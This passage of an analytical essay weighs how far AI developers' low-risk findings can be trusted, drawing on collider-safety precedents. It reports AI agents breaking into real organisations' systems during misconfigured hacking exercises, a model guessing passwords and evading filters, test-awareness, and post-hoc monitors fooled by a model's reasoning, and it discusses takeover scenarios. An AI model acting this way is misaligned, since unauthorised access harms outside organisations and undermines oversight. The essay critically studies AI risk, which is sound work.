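Kent complains that, in practice, the limit has been whatever seemed right to the scientists a laboratory's managers happened to consult. Those scientists may be sincere, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public will accept, and the early descriptions of the RHIC bounds suggest that some had not thought about it much. He wants people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to start serious research on whether the experiment can meet them long before it is due to run. He also wants the debate to include experts with no stake in the outcome.

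It matters most to set the limit before a laboratory builds its machine. Afterwards, everyone involved knows which limits the machine would pass, and it is hard to ignore that when choosing one. Kent doubts that a complete consensus is possible, and would settle for a range of carefully argued published opinions. Experts without a stake may be scarcer than he hopes, since the people who understand a collider best are usually those who want its results. Kent himself acknowledges financial support from CERN in his critique. The funding didn't soften his criticism, but a suspicious reader could have used it against him had he found the bounds adequate.

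Even an impartial expert can't consent on other people's behalf. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who is held up by an opening drawbridge and asks his passengers whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing them all. They would refuse. Häggström says that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost nobody.

It is less clear what asking for consent would involve. In medicine, each patient can refuse a treatment. If each of eight billion people could veto a technology, no large project would ever go ahead. If they can't, some will bear the risk without having agreed to it, and Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that this should no longer be called informed consent. Häggström would accept collective consent instead, through elections in which well-informed voters treat the danger from AI as a central issue, but he sees nothing like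 that at present.

National elections also exclude people in other countries. The American government authorised RHIC, and even a perfectly informed national vote on the decision would have consulted fewer than one in twenty of the people at risk.

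## Can AI developers' findings of low risk be relied on?

AI companies largely decide for themselves whether a new system is safe enough to release, and then publish their reasons, whereas Brookhaven's physicists needed government approval to run RHIC. On 24 July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system card, a document of nearly 200 pages about the model's abilities, faults and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates one kind of catastrophic risk as "very low". Three weeks later the company raised this rating to "low" in a broader risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

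### The argument for Claude Opus 5

An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Anthropic assessed the risk that a misaligned model with wide access to an organisation's systems could quietly do something that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The company has worked from a list of eight ways this could happen. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, sets them out in its review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The list includes hidden copies of a model running inside the company, sabotage of research at other AI developers, and interference with decisions in major governments.

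Anthropic had already graded this risk "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview in April and Claude Fable 5 in June, so its argument for Opus 5 only had to show that the model was no riskier.

| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from the earlier models was very low | Its assessments of April and June | A flaw in those assessments, or a danger missing from the list |
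| Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 | Benchmarks and use by its own staff | Abilities that neither brought out |
| Opus 5 behaves no more worryingly | Automated audits, and monitoring of training and internal use | Better behaviour under test, or bad behaviour in conditions nobody tried |
| Opus 5 is not unusually good at acting covertly | Two tests of covert action, where its stealth rates were below Mythos Preview's | Deliberately poor performance on the tests |

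Anthropic combines dozens of benchmarks into one capability score. Opus 5 scored 162.1, and Mythos 5, another configuration of the same model as Fable 5, scored 161.3. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the evidence supports "about as capable" better than "less capable".

Anthropic did find that Opus 5 sometimes misbehaved. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored during internal use, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. An early version that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not think occasional actions like these reflected significant risk, because the model was only trying to finish its task.

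The June verdict relies on April's, and the July verdict relies on both, so the three are not independent arguments for low risk. The April verdict was also narrower than it may have looked. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic amended some passages to make clear that they covered only failures similar to those it had already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

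Suppose the minister is 95% sure of each of the four claims in the table. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 19%. It is 5% if they can only be false together, and 20% if no two can be false at once. Not every false claim would make the model dangerous, but the chance of a flaw is far higher than the 1 in 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used as an illustration, and 95% is a generous figure for a claim about something nobody has observed.

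### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Anthropic separately considered whether Opus 5 could automate AI research, which might make progress dangerously fast. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic used to show that a model was below the threshold simply by finding that it failed research tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do.

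Opus 5 beat the thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic says that the tests are no longer evidence that the model falls short, and its verdict doesn't rely on them. Its main evidence is now the experience of its staff, who used Opus 5 every day and did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic also cites internal measures that show no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, but it publishes only some of them, for competitive reasons.

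The same thing had happened with Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of the relevant tests were saturated, meaning models scored too well for the results to be informative. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion primarily on a survey of 16 employees. These employees probably know better than anyone whether a model can do their jobs, but they work for the company that wants to sell it, and outsiders can't check their impressions the way Weaver and Wood redid the ignition calculation.

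The finding on novel biological weapons relies on even less evidence. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged it less capable, partly because of three trials in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a harmless protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one trial. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one trial and none in the other, where it produced nothing for the last eight hours. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a commentary on the system card, replies that Anthropic should consider what a smart user could get out of the model, and that no smart user would let it sit idle for eight hours. He is right that this kind of failure shows little about what the model could do with better instructions, and three trials are a tiny sample.

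For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic could not tell for certain whether Opus 5 would significantly help people with basic scientific training, so it assumed the model would and relied on safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. This assumption is prudent, but it makes Anthropic's risk assessment depend on the safeguards working. In August Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its rating for this danger, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

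OpenAI and Google also organise their assessments around dangerous abilities. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded a model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity as low, medium, high or critical and took the worst grade as the overall one, according to Häggström. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" for its models, and internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches one.

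Such a grade determines what precautions the company's rules require, but it isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI also publishes less of its reasoning than Anthropic does. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the model's system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

The simplest reassurance a developer can give is that its model is not able to cause a catastrophe, but developers are becoming less able to say this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that the model won't use it or that somebody will stop it in time, and both are much harder to show than inability.

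### How low is "very low"?

The summary of the Fable 5 system card first described the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. If the grades had been numerical, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, someone would probably have noticed the error before publication.

In Anthropic's pilot report on misalignment, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) also qualified their finding, calling the risk very low but "not fully negligible". The report on Opus 4.6 used nearly the same words. That phrase could describe a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million. Even with an exact figure, the minister couldn't work out expected deaths, because Anthropic is rating the chance that a model helps to bring about a later catastrophe, and it doesn't say how much more likely that catastrophe would become.

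In its August report, Anthropic came closer to a calculation. It divided the risk by type of misalignment and wrote each part as a product of three factors, such as how likely that type is and how likely the safeguards are to fail. But it graded most of the factors in words, so the products can't be calculated. Three "low" factors give 1 in 1,000 if "low" means 1 in 10, but 1 in a million if it means 1 in 100.

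An invented number would be no improvement, as Compton's three in a million shows. But Anthropic could give a rough range of probabilities for each grade, as the IPCC does, so that readers could at least tell whether they agree.

### Testing something that can recognise a test

Bethe could be confident about nitrogen because physicists had a well-tested theory of how nuclei repel each other. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts an AI model's behaviour from its training, so developers have to observe the model in a sample of situations and hope that it behaves similarly in others. Unlike nitrogen, a model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

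Anthropic found elevated levels of this awareness in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. It responded by running audits with real company code and realistic working environments. Its view that the awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions is a judgment rather than a measured result, though it may well be right.

Häggström had already argued in 2025 that AI evaluations of this sort don't work, for three reasons. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will face. A model clever enough to deceive its testers could pass, so the testers have to assume the model is honest, which they should be checking. And testing a model means giving people access to it, which may be dangerous.

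He calls testing "largely circular, and therefore, strictly speaking, useless" because a model could deceive its testers. This goes too far, since testers can look for an ability to deceive, compare a model's behaviour with and without signs that it is being watched, and examine its internal workings. None of these methods is reliable by itself, but a model would have to defeat all of them to go undetected. His objection is strongest for future models that could do so.

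Häggström also compares the 1946 ignition report with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources without human help, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". He finds this "eerily similar" to the last sentence of the 1946 report, which also recommended further work, and notes that both the bomb test and the release went ahead regardless.

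The wording is similar, but he has the dates wrong. The physicists wrote their report after Trinity, so nobody at the test could have ignored its last sentence. OpenAI, however, already had its own caveat when it released GPT-4. The physicists also had an enormous margin in the energy required, while nobody could calculate a margin for GPT-4.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later built a test inspired by parts of that attack to see whether its own models would behave the same way.

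Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own at the end of July and a fourth in September. In all four, a Claude model was taking part in a simulated hacking exercise but was connected to the real internet because of an error in the set-up. The models gained access to real organisations' systems. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

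Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation. In its September assessment, Anthropic concludes that the models tended to explain away strong evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

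Anthropic's tests missed this because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts. But when it recreated the circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, one of them Opus 5, did so about 30% of the time. The behaviour had been rare because the circumstances were rare. Millions more tests of the usual kind would probably not have revealed the problem.

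The incidents don't refute Anthropic's finding of low risk. Anthropic had rated the risk that misaligned models would substantially enable significantly harmful outcomes as very low, but it had not claimed that no model would break into a company. Its framework was concerned with catastrophes, and nothing close to one happened. The models also did not hide what they had done, coordinate with one another or pursue goals of their own, which fits Anthropic's view of their aims.

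Two earlier statements proved less reliable. The instructions for all four exercises falsely told the model that it had no internet access. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic had also dismissed occasional attempts to get around restrictions on the grounds that the model was only trying to complete its task. The models in the incidents were also trying to complete their tasks, and Anthropic now says that the incidents have changed its view of how severe the consequences of such behaviour can be. This undermines a step in the July argument, although it isn't a failed prediction.

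OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar surprise, in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. Häggström's warning that testing might itself be dangerous has held up well. He was worried about models manipulating their testers, not about hacking, but the harm came before any release and, in the break-ins, from the tests themselves.

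### Safety cases

Engineers in older industries present such arguments in a more disciplined way, through safety cases like the one for the software at Sizewell B. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the debate about safety cases for AI is still at an early stage and that its foundations need rethinking.

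A safety case mainly helps the minister see which claim depends on which evidence, so she can ask how much she doubts each link. For instance, Bloomfield and Littlewood's 4,603 tests without a failure are convincing only if the tests resemble real use. For AI models, that condition is the weakest part of the argument. A model could pass 4,603 ordinary exercises and then do serious harm in four out of five exercises of an unfamiliar kind.

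A safety case is stronger if it rests on two independent arguments, such as that a model is unlikely to want to cause harm and that monitoring would catch it if it tried. Anthropic tested how independent these are by running the transcripts of the three main incidents past several monitoring systems. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated. The same error therefore led the model to attack and caused one of the safeguards to fail.

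Outside reviewers can look for such common faults, and Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving them access. METR reviewed the 2025 pilot report with access to the passages redacted from the public version. Anthropic also asked it to comment on whether those redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR is now investigating the four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and employees, under an initial eight-week agreement. This is much better scrutiny than the atmospheric ignition calculation got before Trinity. But it depends on the company's consent, and it can lead to a correction only if the company or a regulator acts on it.

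### "The findings cover present models"

The developers can fairly reply to much of this criticism that each finding covers particular models at a particular time, not the safety of AI in general, and that they revise it when they learn more. The August report, for example, covers Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, nine days before the company released Opus 5. Raising a risk grade from "very low" to "low" after new incidents is what one would expect from people who take evidence seriously, and it is more than the Brookhaven panel did before Kent criticised it.

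AI developers have also changed their practices. OpenAI withdrew access to its long-running model and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access. In August it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind while it gathered "more evidence of alignment".

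AI developers can learn from failures, because a misaligned model can do limited harm long before any model can do unlimited harm. The physicists who calculated that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere had no smaller ignition to study. So the developers' findings deserve more trust than a single untested calculation would in a field with so little theory.

But revision protects people only if developers discover their errors faster than they build more dangerous models, and their record on this is poor. The classifier gap went unnoticed for most of a year. The earliest of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Between those dates, Anthropic graded the risk from Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Opus 5 as "very low" in each case.

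## Do arguments that AI catastrophe is implausible justify dismissing it?

Developers' findings cover particular models for a limited time. Several researchers have argued more broadly that AI is unlikely to end humanity even after it becomes far more capable. A minister who believed them could focus on other problems. Some of these researchers consider how hard it would be to kill everyone, some look at how slowly technology spreads, and some rely on forecasts by people with a good record of predicting other events.

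### Could an AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a three-person team that started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Their reasoning was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they tried to disprove this hypothesis by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill everyone.

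Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all its farmland, and even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, they would throw up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, though the AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

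Two of the three threats turned out to be possible, though very difficult, routes to extinction, which weakened the hypothesis. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep working after society collapsed. They thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. They gave no probability, and they examined only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

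These four requirements are less reassuring than they sound because they are related, like Kent's conditions for a strangelet disaster. For example, an AI that could deceive and persuade people would also find it easier to gain control of a chemical plant. The study also covers only extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that extinction needs its own argument, since evidence of a terrible disaster is not evidence that isolated groups would die too. But they treat it as one of three permanent endings, along with the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. An AI would not have to kill every isolated group to cause either of the other two.

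### Would it get the chance?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people can prevent AI from acquiring so much power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Electric generators barely affected productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to rearrange their factories before they gained much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

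Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find faults. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything important. They regard AI deception as an engineering problem and would rely on audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs as well as training the model to behave.

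Experience has both undercut and supported Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, and earlier tests had not exposed the fault. On the other hand, the companies responded to limited damage by changing their practices, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to deal with a dangerous technology.

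Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. The one about persuasion is hard to settle, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that getting someone to give £20 to charity shows much about getting them to do something dangerous.

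More importantly, they present their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The median outcome for a homeowner is that her house never burns down, but she should still buy insurance. The minister could agree with their whole essay and still worry about the cases in which it turns out to be wrong.

Slow adoption would protect people less if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. According to the singularity hypothesis, self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this claim depends on assumptions about growth that have too little support, and that its best-known philosophical defenders have not overcome the case for scepticism.

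If Thorstad is right, the minister has one less reason for alarm, but that doesn't prove AI is safe. The four requirements RAND lists don't include an AI that is orders of magnitude smarter than a human.

### What the forecasters thought

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people spent four months making forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting things like elections and wars.

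They disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The figures below come from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median estimate was a 0.38% chance of extinction, which is about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. That is low only in comparison with the experts' median, though people often cite the superforecasters as a reason not to worry. A quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero, which is a much stronger claim.

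Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four tests, while the experts gave 24.6%. The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

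This evidence doesn't give the minister a reason to trust the experts' 3% instead. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks.

Faster progress might not change the extinction estimates much either. Suppose a superforecaster had thought there was a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that such AI would kill everyone, so her estimate of extinction was 0.38%. If she is now certain that powerful AI is coming, her estimate only doubles. To raise it further, she would have to change her mind about what such an AI would do, and scores on a mathematics competition are little evidence about that. But they do show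 that she can be confidently wrong about AI, so she should probably be less sure of the 0.76%.

### Who has to prove what?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Price replied that they had the burden of proof backwards. He borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one would be far worse, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price argues, under the slogan "big bang, low bar", that wrongly ignoring an existential risk would be so harmful that anyone who wants to set it aside, even an AI expert, needs an exceptionally good case.

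Price suggests commercial aviation as a starting point for deciding how good the case against AI catastrophe would have to be. He assumes 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, which gives roughly one accident per ten million flights, and he offers this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. It is crude partly because it is a risk per flight, and he doesn't say whether AI should meet it per model, per year or once for the whole technology. It is also generous, since a one in ten million risk to eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. Even so, it is 38,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median.

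A probability of catastrophe below one in ten million is also far lower than any of the arguments for low risk can support. If an argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100,000 for the total to stay under that figure. Vermeer, Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim it is anywhere near that low.

In a note to their essay on probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof is on people who want governments to restrict AI. Those people must justify their high estimates of the risk, including by answering the suspicion that the estimates are biased upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and consider them irrelevant unless someone uses a low estimate to justify restrictions. They think a democratic state should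 not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Both sides can be partly right, because they are talking about different decisions. Price wants people to take a danger seriously, which may mean paying for research and monitoring. If that turned out to be a mistake, it would waste some money. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about measures such as banning the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. A mistake there could hold back useful work and concentrate power in a few companies. Evidence can justify investigating a danger without justifying a ban, so showing that the case for a ban is weak doesn't show that the danger deserves no attention.

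Price's rule still needs a way to exclude invented risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. The stakes would be high, but nobody would accept that the government now has to disprove the claim. Price responds to Pascal's mugging by saying that we should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The second answer doesn't exclude the aliens, since 80% is far from tiny too. The first is better, because several leading AI researchers are worried about AI, though Price admits that other major figures disagree. This disagreement among experts distinguishes AI from the aliens, but doesn't establish a probability of disaster.

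### Dangers that nobody has named

Vermeer's team considered three threats that people already knew about. Nielsen is more concerned about threats that nobody has discovered. He argues that destructive possibilities are "latent in nature", and that people have repeatedly come across them while looking for something useful. The chemists who developed CFCs for refrigerators did not expect them to damage the ozone layer. (The lithium in Castle Bravo, his main example, is a poor one, since that explanation of the yield is probably false.)

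Nielsen thinks this is more than bad luck, because a deep enough understanding of anything can be used for harm as well as good. Knowing how to help a virus evade the immune system lets biologists deliver better gene therapies, but it would also help someone make a worse disease. An AI much more intelligent than people might make such discoveries ten or a hundred times faster. Nielsen worries most that it would find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity, and he considers this very likely. He acknowledges that people with different backgrounds have very different intuitions about it.

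If Nielsen is right, the absence of a known mechanism is weak evidence of safety, although he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a search would have been to find a mechanism. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10% chance that some unknown method of destroying humanity is within an AI's reach. She asks a team to look for it, and they find nothing. If they had a 95% chance of finding a method that existed, her estimate should fall to about 0.6%, but if they had only a 20% chance, it should fall to about 8%. A few people searching for something that only a much more intelligent machine could discover would presumably have a chance closer to 20%.

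A more ordinary reason why outsiders may not hear of a mechanism is that people who know about it leave it out of what they publish. Nielsen removed a section about particular viruses when he published the text of his talk. He observes that critics call such warnings too vague if they leave out the details and irresponsible if they include them.

One objection is that anyone can allege an unspecified danger in any activity, even dropping a pencil. When nobody has proposed a mechanism, we can't check whether accepted theory allows it, but we can still ask whether that kind of activity tends to uncover new mechanisms. Designing viruses does, as does building a machine to make scientific discoveries, but dropping pencils doesn't.

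The minister can't get a number from this reasoning or use it to decide what to guard against. It also seems to apply to unnamed benefits, since the same machine might discover unnamed defences. Nielsen answers that defence usually takes longer because a whole society has to coordinate it. In 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, even though a single match can start a fire. Nielsen's claim is plausible for fires and diseases, but nobody can know whether it holds for undiscovered dangers.

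### What the error formula does to these estimates

The table shows how the error formula changes different estimates of the risk from AI if the argument behind each has a 10% chance of being flawed. A 10% chance would be too high for arguments based on well-tested physics, but these arguments are about machines that don't exist yet.

| Probability the argument gives | If a flaw leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe | If it leaves a 10% chance |
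|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.38% | 0.44% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 91% |

The formula's correction for the chance of being wrong raises an estimate of one in a million at least a thousandfold but hardly changes an estimate of 5%. It also lowers very high estimates, so it counts against certainty of doom as much as certainty of safety. Forecasters who have already allowed for being wrong should not apply the correction again, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% may already include it.

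The physicist Max Tegmark has called on AI companies to work out the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very advanced AI, before they build one. His own figure is 90%. The name is unfortunate, given that Bethe said Compton made up his number, but publishing the reasoning would at least let other people look for mistakes in it. If Tegmark's calculation has a 20% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 10% chance of losing control, the estimate falls to

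0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Even a critic who is 90% sure that Tegmark is wrong, and who sees no danger if he is, would be left with a 9% risk, because she still gives a 10% chance to his 90% estimate. She can go much lower only if she is almost certain that he is wrong. She might be, if she thinks his estimate rests on unrealistic assumptions about AI systems, just as the creationist's calculation rests on unrealistic assumptions about the first cell.

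The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith got a lower figure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by breaking the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable and can plan strategically | 65% |
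| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways than one that does but is still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, they give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

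Allowing for an ordinary chance of error in the chain changes the result little, as the table of estimates shows. His choice of numbers matters far more. The result would be under 2% if every probability were ten percentage points lower, and about 13% if the first five were ten points higher and the last were certain. The chain describes only one route to catastrophe and leaves out others, such as a person deliberately using an obedient AI to make a disease, so the total risk from AI should be higher than the product of these probabilities.

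Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects to multiplying single best guesses when the true values could differ by orders of magnitude. He calculates a risk of about 1.6%, but says that "means are misleading" and emphasises instead that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Suppose a chain has two premises, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. If they are independent, the product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The risk is 9% or less in three of the four cases, but the average is 25%. The minister needs the average to work out expected deaths, because she has to decide before she knows which case is real. Bates' way of presenting the result is useful for showing how much she could gain from research that told her which case is real.

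### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor would tell the minister to ignore all these figures when making policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar events in the past, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. She can derive the probability from a reliable theory, which works fairly well for asteroids but not for AI. Otherwise she can only report her own judgment, and forecasters' judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

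A good record on other questions doesn't do much to support a forecaster's estimate of AI risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about and report it, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse. So if someone puts the risk from AI at 1% and the truth is one in a million, her record will not show that her estimate is too high.

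They use this to argue that forecasters may be greatly overestimating the danger. They add that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These are fair suspicions. But if a track record can't distinguish 1% from one in a million, it can't support one in a million either. Forecasters who give an event too low a probability normally score very badly if it happens, but after extinction nobody would be left to score them.

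The objection therefore undermines reassuring estimates as much as alarming ones. A minister who discards the experts' 12% must also discard the superforecasters' 0.38%. She shouldn't then act as if the risk were zero, because that would be another estimate, and a bolder one. As Price points out, when she can't avoid a choice and doing nothing is one of the options, she has to work with whatever rough evidence there is.

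Narayanan and Kapoor do not entirely follow their own advice. They reject past technological revolutions as a guide to the probability of extinction by AI, but they rely heavily on electricity and other earlier inventions to argue that AI is a normal technology. These positions are consistent if they use the earlier inventions only to predict how quickly AI will spread. The positions are harder to reconcile when they use the expected slow spread as a reason to think that people will stay in control. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is another claim about probability with no better statistical support than the claims they criticise.

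*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating such risks as a separate category and then giving them less priority. The asteroid example supports that objection, because astronomers kept measuring the asteroid's path until they knew whether it would hit. Atmospheric ignition and strangelets were speculative in the same sense, and physicists investigated both.

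Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to pay for research on risks, monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and strengthen defences such as cybersecurity and the screening of orders that could help someone make a biological weapon. These measures would be worthwhile over a wide range of estimates, so the minister can adopt them without deciding whether the risk is 0.38% or 12%. She can't decide on stricter controls without judging the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, those controls would concentrate power and weaken the defences against misuse. If they are wrong, making powerful AI widely available could make a dangerous system impossible to contain, a danger they acknowledge.
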